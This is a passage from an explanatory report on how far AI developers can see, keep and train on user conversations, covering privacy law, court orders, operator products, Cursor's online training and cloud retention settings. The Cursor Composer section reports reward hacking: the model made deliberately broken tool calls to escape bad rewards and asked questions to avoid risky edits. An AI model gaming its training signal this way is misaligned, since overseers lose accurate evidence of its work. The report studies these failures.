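These terms still applied in late 2026. Anthropic revised its consumer privacy policy in July 2026 but kept the training choice, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, found another version in September, which mainly expanded the section on South Korea.

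### What businesses agree to

OpenAI has kept API data out of training by default since 1 March 2023. Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial services, including the API and the versions of Claude for workplaces, governments and schools. It also did not apply to Claude when used through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud.

In its 2024 *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic promised not to train on customers' content from "paid Services". The June 2025 version, as ConductAtlas records it, drops the word "paid", so the ban appears to cover free use under those terms too.

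King and colleagues object that this creates two tiers, in which organisations get privacy by default while consumers, who are far more numerous, have to ask for it or can't get it. Paying isn't enough to get the better terms, since even an expensive individual Claude subscription comes with consumer terms.

### Why a developer can't simply reuse an operator's chats

In Europe, the division between consumer and business terms also has a basis in law. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), distinguishes between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data for the controller, following its instructions.

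The developer is the controller for its own consumer app, but when an operator builds a product on the API, the operator is normally the controller and the developer is its processor. Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), for instance, Anthropic may use a customer's personal data only to provide or maintain the service and only as the customer has instructed, unless the law requires otherwise.

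Suppose the patient's insurer is in Ireland and its billing assistant runs on Claude. The insurer has decided to use its members' messages to explain bills and draft letters, and Anthropic processes them for that purpose. If Anthropic then decided to use a few thousand of these conversations to help its next model write better letters, it would be setting a new purpose of its own. Under the GDPR, a processor that does this counts as a controller for that use. Anthropic would need its own legal justification and would normally have to inform the members, whom it may have no way to contact. It would also be breaking its contract with the insurer.

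The insurer's agreement wouldn't be enough. Members who asked about a bill probably didn't expect their messages to be passed on for this purpose, so the insurer would also need a legal justification for sharing them. Medical bills also reveal health information, which companies may use only under narrow exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. Anthropic's standard addendum lists "None" under "special categories" of data, the legal term that includes health information, so an insurer would presumably have to negotiate different wording before sending any bills.

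The limits are less clear when a developer wants to find faults. Anthropic may process customers' data to check the service's quality and to repair errors "that impair existing intended functionality". This permission would surely cover a fault that made Claude's letters keep stopping mid-sentence. It might also cover invented legal deadlines, since no insurer intends its assistant to produce them. But developers usually repair such faults with more training, and Anthropic has promised not to train on the conversations that revealed them. It could perhaps study a few of those conversations, then write artificial examples of the same mistake and train on the examples.

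Contracts give developers more freedom to deal with misuse. When a customer leaves, Anthropic must normally delete the customer's data within 30 days, but it may keep whatever it needs to combat harmful use of its services.

### When a developer may train without asking

To train on conversations from its own app, a developer has to choose a legal basis, realistically either consent or legitimate interest. Consent requires the user to agree first, while legitimate interest lets the developer start without asking, though the user can object.

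In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024. It accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interest to train a model, but only after passing a test with three steps:

1. The developer must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as making a chatbot more accurate.
2. It must need the personal data to achieve this. If another method would work as well and intrude less, the developer should use that method.
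3. People's own rights and interests must not outweigh the developer's interest.

Developers could have trouble with the second step if invented prompts and AI judges work nearly as well as real conversations, because it would be harder to argue that training requires the real ones. They could answer that only a real user knows what a model got wrong in her case, and the experiments on user complaints partly support this.

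The third step depends on what people would reasonably expect and on how the developer protects them. The Board's suggested protections include an opt-out that people don't have to justify, and a delay between collecting the data and training on it so that people have time to opt out. Opting out before training matters because, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out, there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model.

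The opinion doesn't approve any company's practice. National regulators still decide individual cases, and they can order a developer to delete unlawfully used data or even the model.

### The proposed change to EU law

The EU may soon settle part of this question in developers' favour. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One clause would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI.

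EU governments have changed their minds about this clause. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they opposed it, even though the EU's data protection bodies had been willing to accept it with safeguards. A June draft left it out, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. But KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that on 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, agreed on a position that includes a similar clause.

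The Council's position is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and must then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reported in early October that the groups in Parliament were still far apart.

In *AI* (2026), the privacy organisation noyb condemned the governments' decision as "digital expropriation". KIberblick notes that many companies already rely on legitimate interest for training, and that the new clause would give this disputed practice a firmer legal basis. Users of a chatbot that already trains on conversations by default and offers an opt-out might notice little difference.

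The clause would probably make even less difference to operators' conversations, because having a legal basis for training doesn't free a processor from its instructions. Another part of the Commission's proposal, a change to the definition of personal data, could have mattered more. If a company replaced people's names with codes, the data would no longer have counted as personal for a recipient that couldn't work out who they were. An insurer could then have removed its members' names and shared their conversations with a developer at less legal risk. But White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition.

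### Health data in the United States

The US has no general federal privacy law, but it has one for health care, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). HIPAA requires a hospital or health insurer to sign a business associate agreement with any supplier that will handle patients' information. The agreement limits what the supplier may do with that information. OpenAI offers one for its API, but it doesn't cover every feature. If an insurer turns on live web search, for example, the agreement doesn't cover those searches.

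HIPAA covers health-care organisations and their suppliers, not apps that patients choose for themselves. It therefore protects a medical bill that a patient discusses with her insurer's assistant, but generally not the same bill pasted into ChatGPT on her own account. A developer that wants to train on real conversations about medical bills is likely to get most of them from its consumer app and very few from insurers or hospitals.

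### Rules that require developers to report or keep conversations

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it, and to preserve what they report for a year. The law doesn't require services to search for this material, but OpenAI scans the images and files that API customers submit. Its zero data retention agreements therefore make an exception for images that appear to contain such material.

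The EU's AI Act places broader duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. These developers must assess and reduce the risks. They must also track serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them to the EU's AI Office. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to monitor their models after release, and the suggested methods include collecting end users' feedback and logging conversations in ways that protect privacy. They also promise to send a first report within two days of learning that a model may have contributed to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or within ten days if it may have contributed to a death.

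Neither the Act nor the code requires developers to store every user's conversations. But a developer without access to them may not learn that an incident happened. If an insurer's assistant told a patient to stop taking a medicine and she became seriously ill, the insurer would probably hear about it long before the developer. The code therefore encourages developers to give operators and users a direct way to report incidents, but this works only if someone suspects the model was involved.

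### The New York Times case

Courts can also require a company to keep conversations. In May 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and hoped to find evidence for their claims in that output.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. API customers with zero data retention weren't affected either, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

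*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep the conversations it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It must also continue to preserve output from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, most of them news sites.

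The publishers also asked for older conversations. They initially wanted 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, but the court settled on a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had to remove identifying details from the sample beforehand. The sample contained no conversations from API customers or ChatGPT's business and university plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In January 2026 the district judge rejected OpenAI's argument that handing over the sample would invade users' privacy, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports, and OpenAI complied.

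Two months later, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In November 2026, the court had still not decided the main question in the case, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

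The preservation order required OpenAI to store conversations but did not give it permission to learn from them. Only a small legal and security team could open them, and only to meet legal obligations. The order may even have reduced the feedback OpenAI gets, since it gave operators a new reason to ask for zero data retention.

### Who is missing from the data?

The conversations that a developer may train on aren't a random sample of its traffic. If a share $q$ of conversations is off limits, and a fault occurs at rate $p_{\text{in}}$ in those the developer can study and $p_{\text{out}}$ in the rest, the true rate is

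$$(1-q)\,p_{\text{in}} + q\,p_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose a developer isn't allowed to use 30% of conversations, and the model invents a legal deadline in 1% of the available conversations but 3% of the others. The developer would measure a rate of 1%, when the true rate is 1.6%. Collecting ten times as many conversations from the same people would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

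People who opt out may well use a chatbot differently. Some have more sensitive problems, and some know more about privacy settings. Their worries are reasonable. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the journalists identified at least one user from the text. Removing names doesn't always prevent this, since a letter that mentions an operation, the hospital and the date may still identify the patient.

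OpenAI can still use opted-out conversations to detect abuse, but not to forecast faults. It presumably also checked its forecasts only against later conversations from users who hadn't opted out. If so, OpenAI couldn't tell from the check how the model behaves with everyone else.

Business terms exclude a different group from training data, including many people who use AI for skilled or regulated work. A hospital billing clerk who handles hundreds of disputed charges a month may know which letters succeed, while a patient with one bill has never written such a letter. By default, the developer can train on the patient's conversation but not the clerk's. This may be partly why developers with millions of users still pay specialists to judge their models' work.

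Some young people's chats are also missing from training data. Anthropic doesn't accept users under 18, and Microsoft lets teenagers use Copilot but doesn't train on their chats if they have signed in. Google trains on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in. King and colleagues think Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably train on teenagers' chats by default, because the companies' policies make no exception for them. Excluding teenagers' chats protects people who can't legally consent, but it also leaves Microsoft with less evidence for improving Copilot's replies to them.

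OpenAI probably has a less complete record of misuse for API customers in countries such as Japan or Canada than for those in the US. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data outside the US must first get approval for special data controls, most of which keep content out of the ordinary abuse monitoring logs. But not every foreign customer asks for local storage, and some of the controls available in Europe still let OpenAI keep certain content.

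Developers can fill some of these gaps by paying people for feedback. A billing clerk might happily judge letters for an hourly fee. But someone who opted out because she didn't want strangers reading about her illness is unlikely to take a job that involves showing them her chats.

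## What can a developer see when another company runs the product?

Even with permission to study an operator's traffic, a developer may struggle to understand it. When the insurer's billing assistant sends a request, the developer receives text that the insurer's software put together. The developer has to guess what the patient wants, whether anyone will check the reply, and sometimes whether a patient is involved.

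Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares agents in Claude Code, which Anthropic runs itself, with agents that other companies built on its API. An agent here is a model with tools that let it take actions, such as editing a file or sending an email. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Claude classified the data, and the researchers saw only grouped results.

| Question | Claude Code | Other companies' agents on the API |
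|---|---|---|
| What could Anthropic study? | Whole sessions | 998,481 separate tool calls |
| How long does the agent work alone? | About 45 seconds in a typical turn, but over 45 minutes in one turn in 1,000 | Unknown |
| Do people supervise it differently as they gain experience? | Yes, they approve fewer steps in advance and interrupt more often | Unknown |
| What is the work? | Overwhelmingly software | Nearly half software, the rest spread over many fields |

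### What whole sessions reveal

In Claude Code, Anthropic can link successive requests and follow a task from start to finish. It measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question, or was stopped by the user. The typical turn length hardly changed in late 2025, but the longest turns, which lasted under 25 minutes in October, were nearly twice as long by January. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that users were also changing their habits.

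Anthropic could also compare new users with experienced ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but watch for trouble instead of checking every step. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

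The interruptions are useful feedback. In about a third of them, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct Claude, and in 17% they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A developer could work on both problems and can tell them apart because it has the surrounding session.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how often the work succeeded, using about 400,000 whole Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude judged whether each person had achieved what they set out to do, and looked for solid evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. When success required such evidence, 15% of sessions succeeded if the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% if the user seemed at least moderately skilled. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the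 time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Claude judged users' expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well for other reasons may therefore have made the user look more expert. Still, a developer can look for faults where novices give up. Even here, Anthropic couldn't tell whether anybody used the code afterwards.

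### A million actions, one at a time

On the API, the operator's software usually runs the tools. When the model outputs a search call, the software runs the search and sends the result back to the model in a new request. A task with 40 steps can therefore reach Anthropic as 40 requests, and Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which ones belong together.

Matching requests by their text can be difficult. Each one often repeats what came before, but an operator's software may shorten the history to save money, hand part of the work to a second agent with fresh instructions, or run hundreds of nearly identical tasks at once. Matching would also mean comparing large amounts of customers' text, and Anthropic wants the industry to develop privacy-protecting ways to link requests.

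Without the links, a developer can miss faults that involve more than one step. Suppose the billing assistant looks up the wrong member's claim and passes the text to a second agent, which writes the letter. The letter matches the claim, so someone who examined only the second step would find nothing wrong.

Anthropic had Claude assess each tool call based on the system prompt and the preceding conversation. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

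The figure for human involvement could be wrong in either direction. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for example because the agent was processing a message a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper limit. But an operator may have staff review the agent's work later, without that review appearing in the data Anthropic receives. If enough operators do this, the true share could be higher than the estimate.

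Anthropic also had trouble telling real actions from simulated ones. One group of tool calls came from agents trading cryptocurrency on their own, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether real money had moved. The group with the highest risk score involved adding hidden backdoors to software to steal access keys. Anthropic believes many actions of this kind were tests. A developer that searches its API traffic for its model's worst behaviour may therefore find many safety tests run by other people.

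Anthropic sometimes needed data from Claude Code to interpret what it saw on the API. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of API tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One explanation is that people can't approve every step of a long task. Another, which comes from the Claude Code data, is that complex tasks come from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom. Anthropic can't test the second explanation on the API because it doesn't know how experienced the users are. The age of an operator's account doesn't show how long each user has used the product.

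Despite these gaps, API traffic covers a wide range of uses. It comes from thousands of customers and includes requests from agents that retrieve patients' medical records, give advice during fires, and move containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory. Anthropic could have studied Claude Code for years without learning much about any of these uses. If a model handles medical records badly, the evidence is more likely to be in the API traffic, although it will be harder to interpret.

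The sample counts tool calls, however, so it exaggerates uses that need many of them. If a coding agent makes 100 tool calls to fix a bug and a billing assistant makes two to write a letter, one bug counts as much as 50 letters. Software accounts for nearly half of the tool calls, but its share of the products that operators have built may be much smaller. To protect privacy, Anthropic also left out groups of actions that came from only a few customers, so the most unusual uses are missing.

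### How an operator changes the evidence

A developer that reads an operator's request can usually see the system prompt, but the prompt may not explain the reply. Suppose the billing assistant refuses to tell the patient that she can wait to pay while she disputes the charge. If the insurer's instructions forbid that advice, the model followed them. If they don't, the model may be too cautious. Or the insurer's software may have inserted an outdated policy document, or cut off the half of her message where she asked about waiting.

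The developer may not see the user's words even when the user pays the developer directly. Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, and some users connect it to their own accounts with a model's developer, which then bills them. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, their requests still pass through Cursor's servers, where Cursor builds the final prompt. The developer therefore receives text that Cursor wrote or rearranged.

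Operators' software can also make it hard for a developer to tell, by counting requests, how many people used the assistant and how many of them ran into a problem. The insurer's 10,000 members all appear under its single account. A single letter might produce three requests that seem unrelated, one to sort the patient's question, one to draft the letter and one to check its tone.

The patient will complain to the insurer's support desk if she complains to anyone. Less obvious reactions may not be recorded. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with Continue, an open-source coding assistant that suggests code as the user types. The standard version didn't report whether people accepted its suggestions, so the researchers had to add that reporting before they could train on the reactions. An operator with no plans to train a model has little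 reason to do the same.

### What operators can send back

The scrambled IDs that OpenAI recommends for blocking individual end users could also help a developer group requests by person and estimate how long each person has used a product. But they wouldn't be enough to link sessions, since one person can have several tasks running at once, and an agent may work overnight with no user present. Operators would also need to send an ID for each task.

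Some ways of using an API already keep the whole conversation together. For example, OpenAI stores conversations created through its Conversations endpoint until the operator deletes them, which should make the order of events much easier to follow. But the endpoint isn't available with zero data retention, so the operators with the most sensitive conversations are the least likely to use it.

Developers can offer customers something in return for data. OpenAI, for example, gives some customers free use of its models if they share their traffic. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API had a similar effect, because they let Google use text from the free version, but not the paid version, to improve its products. Google also told customers not to send personal or confidential information through the free version, which would rule out the patient's bill. In the same year, Anthropic let organisations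 opt in to sharing their Claude Code sessions for training, but those sessions came from Anthropic's own product rather than from operators' products.

These offers probably attract an unrepresentative group of operators. A company with a homework app may accept free tokens, while a health insurer would need much more than a discount to justify the legal risk. The developer would then learn much more about homework than about denied claims.

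Developers can instead leave some of the monitoring to the operator. OpenAI makes operators with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. This is reasonable, since those operators know their users best, but an operator that finds a fault in the model can fix it with a new instruction and never tell OpenAI.

### Cursor trains on its own users' reactions

Operators can also use the feedback themselves. Cursor offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but it has also trained its own models and sees how people react to them.

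Its first public example was Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as someone types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for making a suggestion is

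$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets a higher average reward by making a suggestion when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%, and by staying silent when the chance is lower. Cursor's actual reward also depends on other factors, such as the size of the suggestion.

Training a model on users' reactions to its suggestions requires reactions to the current version, because each round of training changes what the model suggests. Cursor's Tab model handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect enough reactions for the next round. A developer whose model runs in another company's product would find this hard to copy, because most operators want a model to stay the same until they have tested its replacement.

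The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). For example, if users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79. The main benefit was therefore fewer unwanted suggestions.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor had started with an open-source model and specialised it for how people use Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor was turning users' responses into rewards and could release an improved version about every five hours. Before each release, Cursor ran its standard tests to check that nothing had become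 much worse.

One argument for using real people is that a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it. An artificial coding task can reproduce the files and commands quite faithfully, but it can't reproduce a programmer who changes her mind. In live trials of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and the first two measures are presumably close to what Cursor was training the model to improve. But with so many users, even a 2% gain means people keep a lot of code they would otherwise have thrown away.

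Composer also learned to cheat by making broken tool calls when it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken calls, so the model avoided a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In another case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object. That may be true of crude tricks, but a clarifying question often looks considerate. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and a developer that received only users' ratings might have missed it for longer.

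Cursor's editor also runs other developers' models, but those developers learn much less than Cursor does. When someone picks a Claude model and deletes its edit an hour later, Cursor can record the deletion. Anthropic finds out only if the user mentions it to the model or Cursor passes it on.

Cursor's June 2026 terms allowed it to share prompts and "limited telemetry" with a developer if a newer user had turned off Privacy Mode and chosen that developer's model. The prompts would add little, since the developer needs them to run the model anyway. The telemetry might be more useful, depending on whether it included reactions such as deleted edits. Cursor removed the sentence allowing the sharing in July (ConductAtlas, 2026), but that doesn't prove it stopped.

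### SpaceX buys Cursor

A developer can also get an operator's feedback by buying the operator. SpaceX merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. That June, Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX would buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock, to get a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Verdict.

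xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, was already using Cursor's data by then. The two companies trained Grok 4.5 together, and Cursor reports that the training included trillions of tokens of its data on how users work with code and software tools. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published two days before the purchase closed, adds that the newer model had extra training on "anonymized Cursor workflow data" to make it better at coding and agent tasks. Neither description reveals how much of the data consisted of people's reactions, or how much those reactions helped.

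Some users may not have expected this. An undated entry for Cursor in Slack's app directory says that Cursor may store limited data from people who turn off Privacy Mode, but "never for third-party training". Cursor could reply that a model it helped train doesn't belong to a third party.

The companies have disclosed less about what has happened since the purchase:

- In announcing that the deal had closed, Cursor promised stronger and cheaper models but didn't mention user data.
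- Cursor's data-use page of 3 September, which ConductAtlas archived, promises not to train on customers' data when Privacy Mode is on. When it is off, Cursor may use prompts, code and editing actions to train "our models".
- Cursor's privacy policy of 11 October allows it to share personal data with affiliates, including a company that controls it, according to ConductAtlas. They may use the data in ways consistent with the policy.
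- SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, gives June 2026 as the latest date for the training data. It adds that SpaceXAI keeps refining the model on newer data, without specifying where that data comes from.

Cursor therefore appears to be allowed to share at least some data with SpaceX. But these statements don't establish whether SpaceXAI has trained on anything Cursor collected after the purchase, or whether "our models" now includes Grok.

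The purchase also led OpenAI, which supplied Cursor with models, to announce on 28 August that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November and not provide it with future models. OpenAI explains in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it usually relies on custom contracts with large partners to make sure they follow its terms and use its models safely. It said it no longer trusted this arrangement because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI and Musk are rivals with a long legal dispute, so safety may not have been the only motive. But the reliance on contracts makes sense, since OpenAI can't directly watch what happens inside a partner's product.

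OpenAI later extended the deadline without announcing a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), so in early December people could still choose an OpenAI model in an editor owned by a competitor. If they disliked the model's code and deleted it, the competitor could find out more easily than OpenAI could.

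## What changes when a cloud provider sells the model or the customer runs it?

OpenAI at least receives the prompts when a programmer uses one of its models in Cursor, but it may not receive them when an insurer uses the same model through a cloud provider. That depends on who operates the machines that run the model, and the insurer can't always tell from the bill.

### Who handles the conversation?

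AWS, Google and Microsoft all sell both Claude and OpenAI's models, under different arrangements:

| Route | Runs the model | Stores any retained text | Checks for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Google | Google, perhaps with Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
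| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, in some cases on Microsoft's cloud | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| OpenAI models on Google Cloud | Presumably Google | Google | Google, perhaps with OpenAI |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

The two versions of Claude on Google Cloud have almost the same name. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor for one and Google for the other.

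The contrast is sharpest in Foundry, Microsoft's service for building with AI models. If the insurer picks an OpenAI model, Microsoft hosts it and promises that prompts and replies are not available to OpenAI. If the insurer picks Claude, Anthropic runs the model, either on its own infrastructure or on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. On Azure, Anthropic reviews text that its safety systems flag but stores that text on Azure. Classifier scores and usage figures, which contain no prompts, go to Anthropic's systems elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. The Fable models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

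This arrangement gives Anthropic more to learn from, but Anthropic also loses customers because of it. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow Claude through Foundry because of data handling. Microsoft had no European data zone for Claude at the time.

When a cloud provider suspects abuse, it contacts its own customer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS emails the address on the AWS account and may suspend the customer's access if nobody answers. Google's staff may also ask the customer for an explanation. Microsoft may limit the customer's access, or ask a customer that had arranged an exemption from human review to give it up. None of the three promises to tell the model's developer. If someone uses the insurer's billing assistant to write fraudulent claims, AWS may email the insurer's IT department without telling Anthropic.

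How much the cloud provider can see depends partly on the customer's size and on the model. For most models, Google may log suspicious prompts, but by default it exempts large customers with a negotiated master agreement. For the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* allows Google to store every prompt and reply outside the customer's account for up to 30 days, and authorised staff may read them if necessary.

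Google can also be unable to read its largest customers' conversations with its models, even when the models run on its own cloud. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity limits, Google Cloud keeps the logs inside the customer's environment, and its staff are not allowed to review the logs of customers with a master agreement.

### Bedrock's retention settings

An AWS customer chooses a retention mode, which sets the most that AWS may do with its text on Bedrock. This is how the modes worked in October 2026, according to AWS:

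| Mode | What AWS may do | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| none | Process the text without storing it | Nothing |
| default | Follow the model's own policy, which may include storing text for safety | Nothing |
| aws_review | Store text and have AWS staff review it, if the model requires this | Nothing |
| provider_data_share | Now the same as aws_review | Nothing now, but prompts and replies under the June 2026 terms |

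The modes run from strictest to loosest. Bedrock refuses a request if the customer's mode is stricter than the model allows. The strictest mode allowed for Claude Fable 5.1 is aws_review, so an insurer whose account is set to "none" gets an error instead of the letter it requested.

The insurer can set a looser mode for a single project. It might keep its main account on "none" and test Fable 5.1 in a project set to aws_review. A looser mode doesn't make AWS store more than a model requires. If the insurer also used Claude Opus 4.8 in the test project, AWS wouldn't keep that text, because Opus 4.8 allows "none".

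For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps and automatically scans all traffic, and its staff may read what the scan flags. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only flagged traffic, and only for automated checks. Both policies are exceptions to AWS's usual practice, which still applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Customers could easily avoid stricter monitoring of these models by running them somewhere else.

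Anthropic never receives some customers' text, but it still decides which Bedrock customers may use its restricted models without retention. It might therefore know that an insurer had asked for an exemption, and presumably why, without seeing any of the letters.

### Did Fable conversations leave AWS?

When AWS began selling Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, customers could use it only in provider_data_share mode. AWS warned in its launch notice that once customers opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". In its documentation that month, AWS also said it would share prompts and replies with Anthropic for up to 30 days (AWS, June 2026). Anthropic required the retention to catch misuse that is visible only across many requests.

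Anthropic described the same arrangement differently. In launch week, the security firm Securosis pointed out that, according to Anthropic's support page, retained data from Bedrock stayed in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis suggested that both descriptions could be true if AWS stored the text and Anthropic's reviewers read it there. That would still have given Anthropic access that no developer had previously had on Bedrock.

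Customers had often chosen Bedrock to avoid sharing inference data with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a German practitioner who called the change a "deal breaker". It also quotes someone with health data who had signed a HIPAA agreement with AWS and asked whether they now needed one with Anthropic. On 12 June, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, citing a US export control directive. Customers had had access to the models for only three days.

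By 1 September the data-sharing requirement had changed. In Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock*, an engineer switched an account from provider_data_share to aws_review and noted that the new model didn't require sharing with Anthropic. AWS's October documentation calls provider_data_share a legacy mode and says Bedrock doesn't share content with developers "today". Its November page on abuse detection says the same.

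The July version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and the version updated for Fable 5.2 both say that retained Bedrock data stays in AWS. Current documentation from both companies therefore indicates that the text stays with AWS and that AWS reviews it. It doesn't establish whether AWS sent Anthropic any conversations in June, when AWS's terms allowed this.

For Google Cloud, the two companies' accounts still conflicted in November 2026. Google's documentation required customers to enable data sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring in order to use Fable 5, but according to Anthropic's help page, the data stays in Google's cloud. Google's paragraph mentions none of the later Fable models, so it may be out of date. But the same page describes Google "and Model Providers" using automated tools on the logs, so Anthropic's software might examine the text without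 it leaving Google's cloud, though a customer would have to ask to be sure.

### Claude Platform on AWS

Amazon's customers can also buy Claude through a service that gives Anthropic the conversations. Claude Platform on AWS uses the customer's AWS login and bills through AWS, but Anthropic runs the service and handles the data under its own terms. To sign up, the customer creates an Anthropic organisation and enters its name, country and intended use. Anthropic therefore knows who the insurer is and what it plans to do, as it would if the insurer had bought from Anthropic directly.

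The service's main advantage is that new models and features usually arrive on the same day as on Anthropic's own API. Its main drawback is that AWS's security certifications don't cover it, so AWS recommends Bedrock to customers that need its HIPAA eligibility or its approvals for sensitive US government work.

The location of data doesn't reliably show who controls it. In July 2026, AWS told customers that Anthropic would process their data outside AWS, in a location Anthropic chose. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, workspaces created since 18 September process and store their text on AWS infrastructure. An insurer with a new workspace might truthfully tell its members that their messages stay on Amazon's computers, even though Anthropic would still hold them.

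### What feedback survives on a cloud route?

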